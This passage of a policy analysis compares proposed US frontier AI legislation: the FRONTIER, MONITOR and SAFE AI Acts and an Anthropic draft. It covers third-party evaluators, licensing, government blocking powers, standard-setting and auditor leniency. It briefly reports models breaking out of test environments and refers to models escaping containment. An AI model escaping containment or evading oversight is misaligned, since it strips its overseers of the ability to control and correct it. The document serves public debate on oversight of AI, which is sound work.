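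The evaluators would get far better access than METR had at Anthropic. The developer must give them the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably need. It may impose narrow confidentiality rules, but the evaluators must describe any serious limit on their access in their report. At least every six months, they send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not hide a bad result the way some New York employers seem to have. A named person signs each report and certifies that it leaves out nothing material.

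According to the summary of the July bill by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), three sets of rules, including those for licensing evaluators, are due within 180 days. A very large developer then has up to a year after the first licence to hire an evaluator, and the first report may come six months after that. If the first licence took three months to issue, the report could arrive 27 months after the president signed the bill.

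Under the July version, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, even if only the developer's own staff used it. The Secretary would presumably have to find an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is present or impending.

### Approval, inspection or a petition

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the four that creates a full licensing regime. In September, Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and argued that legislation must require them at every developer (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). His bill, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, combines private verification with government approval before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already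 does. It could still improve on the administration's handling of GPT-5.6 if it gave developers the published criteria and deadlines they lacked in June.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the public or the developer's own employees start using them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, such as breaking into another company's computers.

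The draft also covers how models are built. Officials at the government's testing centre, known until recently as CAISI, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, and could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. When Anthropic met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research in November, only Anthropic could decide how to respond, whereas this draft would have let officials decide too.

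Anthropic's draft leaves the release decision with the developer unless a court intervenes. Third-party evaluators must assess models and company practices for catastrophic risk, but they need no licence, have no official standard to meet and certify their own competence. To block a model, the Commerce Department must petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from anything the evaluators found. The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and it must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the government could act only against imminent, catastrophic risks.

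Some of the criticism of this draft was misplaced. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Critics quoted by Tech Times UK accused Anthropic of dictating an acceptable body count. But the threshold determines when a special set of rules applies and does not make smaller harms lawful. The July FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 use the same figures.

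### The water-supply model under each text

Suppose every text is fully in force and the developer in the invented case is large enough for all of them to apply. The evaluators have reported that the model helps users plan an attack on a city's water supply, and the chief executive wants to release the model on Monday.

Under the FRONTIER Act, she needs nobody's approval to release the model. The Under Secretary received the report at the same time she did, so the Secretary of Commerce has a signed warning and can try to stop the release over the weekend. If he does nothing and an attack follows, legislators can ask him why he ignored it. The evaluator is also accountable for the report, because its licence depends on the quality of its work.

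A developer might tell the Secretary that its model only repeats what people can already find online. The July text allows that defence if the information is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this type. A developer therefore probably could not avoid a block by showing that its competitors' models give the same help, which was Anthropic's main argument about Fable 5. This prevents every developer from defending its model by pointing to the others, but it also means that officials could block one company's model while equally dangerous ones stayed on sale.

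Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays off the market until officials approve it. They do not have to make a case against it. If they read the report and approve the model anyway, they have to defend that decision. If they take four months over a harmless model, the delay hurts the developer and its customers, and the officials will probably hear more about it from the developer than from anyone else.

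Government staff would have found the problem earliest under the SAFE AI Act, before the developer's employees began using the model. The model would fail the official standard unless the standard was lax, and the Secretary could block it. The liability rule might add little, because it covers actions against third parties that the developer did not intend the model to take, which differ from an attack that a user plans with the model's help.

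Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could have hired less thorough auditors than those in the invented case, and the report might never have existed. Even if it had hired the same auditors, Commerce would still have to persuade a judge, who owes their findings no deference. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, but Commerce would need its technical evidence ready by then. If the model went on sale and an attack followed, Commerce could blame the judge for refusing to act, and the judge could answer that Commerce had not proved its case. Judges give written reasons and higher courts can reverse them, but voters cannot remove a federal judge for a mistaken ruling.

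Even this last text would be hard to exclude under the strict definition, because a court is outside the developer, its orders are binding, and the judge who signs them has to justify them. Yet the draft would make a refusal much less likely than the MONITOR Act would. Two laws can therefore both provide for an outside veto and still differ greatly in how likely they are to block a model.

### Who should write the standard?

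On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate, in a letter published by ARI (2026). The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked that "the government, not AI companies" set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They also wanted compulsory, independent audits, more testing both before companies use models internally and before they release them, and for states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

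The SAFE AI Act would meet all three requests, and the revised FRONTIER Act would meet only the last two. Anthropic's draft would make evaluations compulsory, but it would displace state laws and never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The letter does not propose licensing, and it describes the companies' voluntary transparency as welcome progress. It treats binding standards as the minimum for an adequate framework, whatever else people call governance.

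Jacobs made a similar argument when *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) appeared on 19 November. "No industry gets to police itself," she said, pointing out that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments.

The case for leaving standards partly to evaluators is that nobody yet knows what a good standard for a frontier model would be, and whatever officials write may soon be out of date. The EU postponed its main high-risk rules because the technical standards were not ready. The July FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence when new technology makes the evaluator's methods obsolete, so evaluators would have to keep improving their tests even if Congress never returned to the subject.

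Anthropic's draft has no such mechanism. If the draft became law, it would displace the state laws, and only another act of Congress could then make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage leads, told Hashim that a law that displaces state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. The objection is especially awkward for Anthropic because the company expects AI to change very quickly.

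### Will evaluators compete to be lenient?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that auditors would compete under Anthropic's draft to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". The old audit market in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors, supports his prediction.

Bullock and Purser both preferred the July FRONTIER Act to the sponsors' earlier draft. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Bullock called it "meaningfully better", and Purser of AVERI, which exists to promote audits, praised its strong auditing provisions. The bill requires evaluators to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose who funds them. An evaluator loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed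 to carry out. This exception gives evaluators a reason to report problems in writing.

But Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates too, and that threat did little good while nobody routinely re-checked their readings. An evaluator of AI models might be lenient for years before a disaster exposed the leniency, since most dangerous models will not cause a disaster in any given year. The July bill also lets the developer choose and pay its evaluator. Given the Gujarat evidence, the obvious fix is for the Under Secretary to assign evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

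Government evaluators have no client to please, but the SAFE AI Act would need many more of them than the government has. Placing five evaluators at each of six companies would take 30 people. If each cost $300,000 a year, they would use $9 million of the testing centre's current $10 million budget. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to share its views, as some FAA managers did with Boeing. The evaluators would also work for an administration that has been drawing the centre's senior officials closer to the White House.

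### Why Anthropic wants a judge

After the June letter about Fable 5, Anthropic had reason to distrust the Commerce Department. Under the company's draft, Commerce would have had to show a judge why the model was dangerous before restricting it. Anthropic could have presented its tests of weaker models, and the judge would have had to address them in a written decision. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against it than worried about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

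This fear deserves more weight than some of the draft's critics give it. The SAFE AI Act would give the power to block models to the same office that sent the June letter. Its sponsors promise due process and say the emergency power targets models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Those assurances would restrain a Secretary only if someone could quickly challenge a blocking decision in court.

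When a US agency issues an order itself, the company usually has to obey first and sue afterwards. Unless a statute says otherwise, the judge then asks whether the agency stayed within its powers and had reasonable grounds in the evidence before it, and does not normally decide the technical question afresh. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would instead rule first and decide every question herself. Regulators in some fields already work this way. The Justice Department, for example, has to persuade a court before it can block a merger.

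A mistaken merger usually does less irreversible damage than a mistaken release might. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *D* the harm if people use a dangerous model, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected harm than release when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If *D* is 99 times *C*, the government should block a model that has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, a threshold of 50%. A judge who applied that threshold to whether a catastrophe would happen would allow a model with a 40% chance of causing one. If Commerce had to prove only that a serious risk existed, the same judge could block the model. What the law requires Commerce to prove may therefore matter more than whether a judge or a minister decides.

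Calvin objects that Anthropic's draft tells the court to consider the harm done by blocking a model, but not the harm done by leaving it on sale. Commerce's whole case would be about the second harm, so a judge could hardly overlook it. Still, the developer's lawyers could quote the one-sided instruction to argue against a block.

Anthropic partly conceded after the criticism. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security, and with ways of handling models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research, where he thinks it improves on July's FRONTIER Act.

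Congress could address much of Anthropic's concern without making Commerce win in court first. It could let the Secretary halt a model immediately, with written reasons, but have the order expire after two weeks unless a judge extended it. The developer would then lose at most two weeks of sales to an order that the Secretary could not defend. Officials would also have to produce their evidence before the dispute ended, which they never had to do in June.

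When the powers take effect may matter as much as who decides how to use them. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, a delay that Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the Act's biggest problem. If the next Congress passed it in March 2027, the government's standards and resident evaluators would arrive around September 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model in an emergency, but would depend largely on the developers, or on whatever testing they had agreed to, to learn that an emergency existed.
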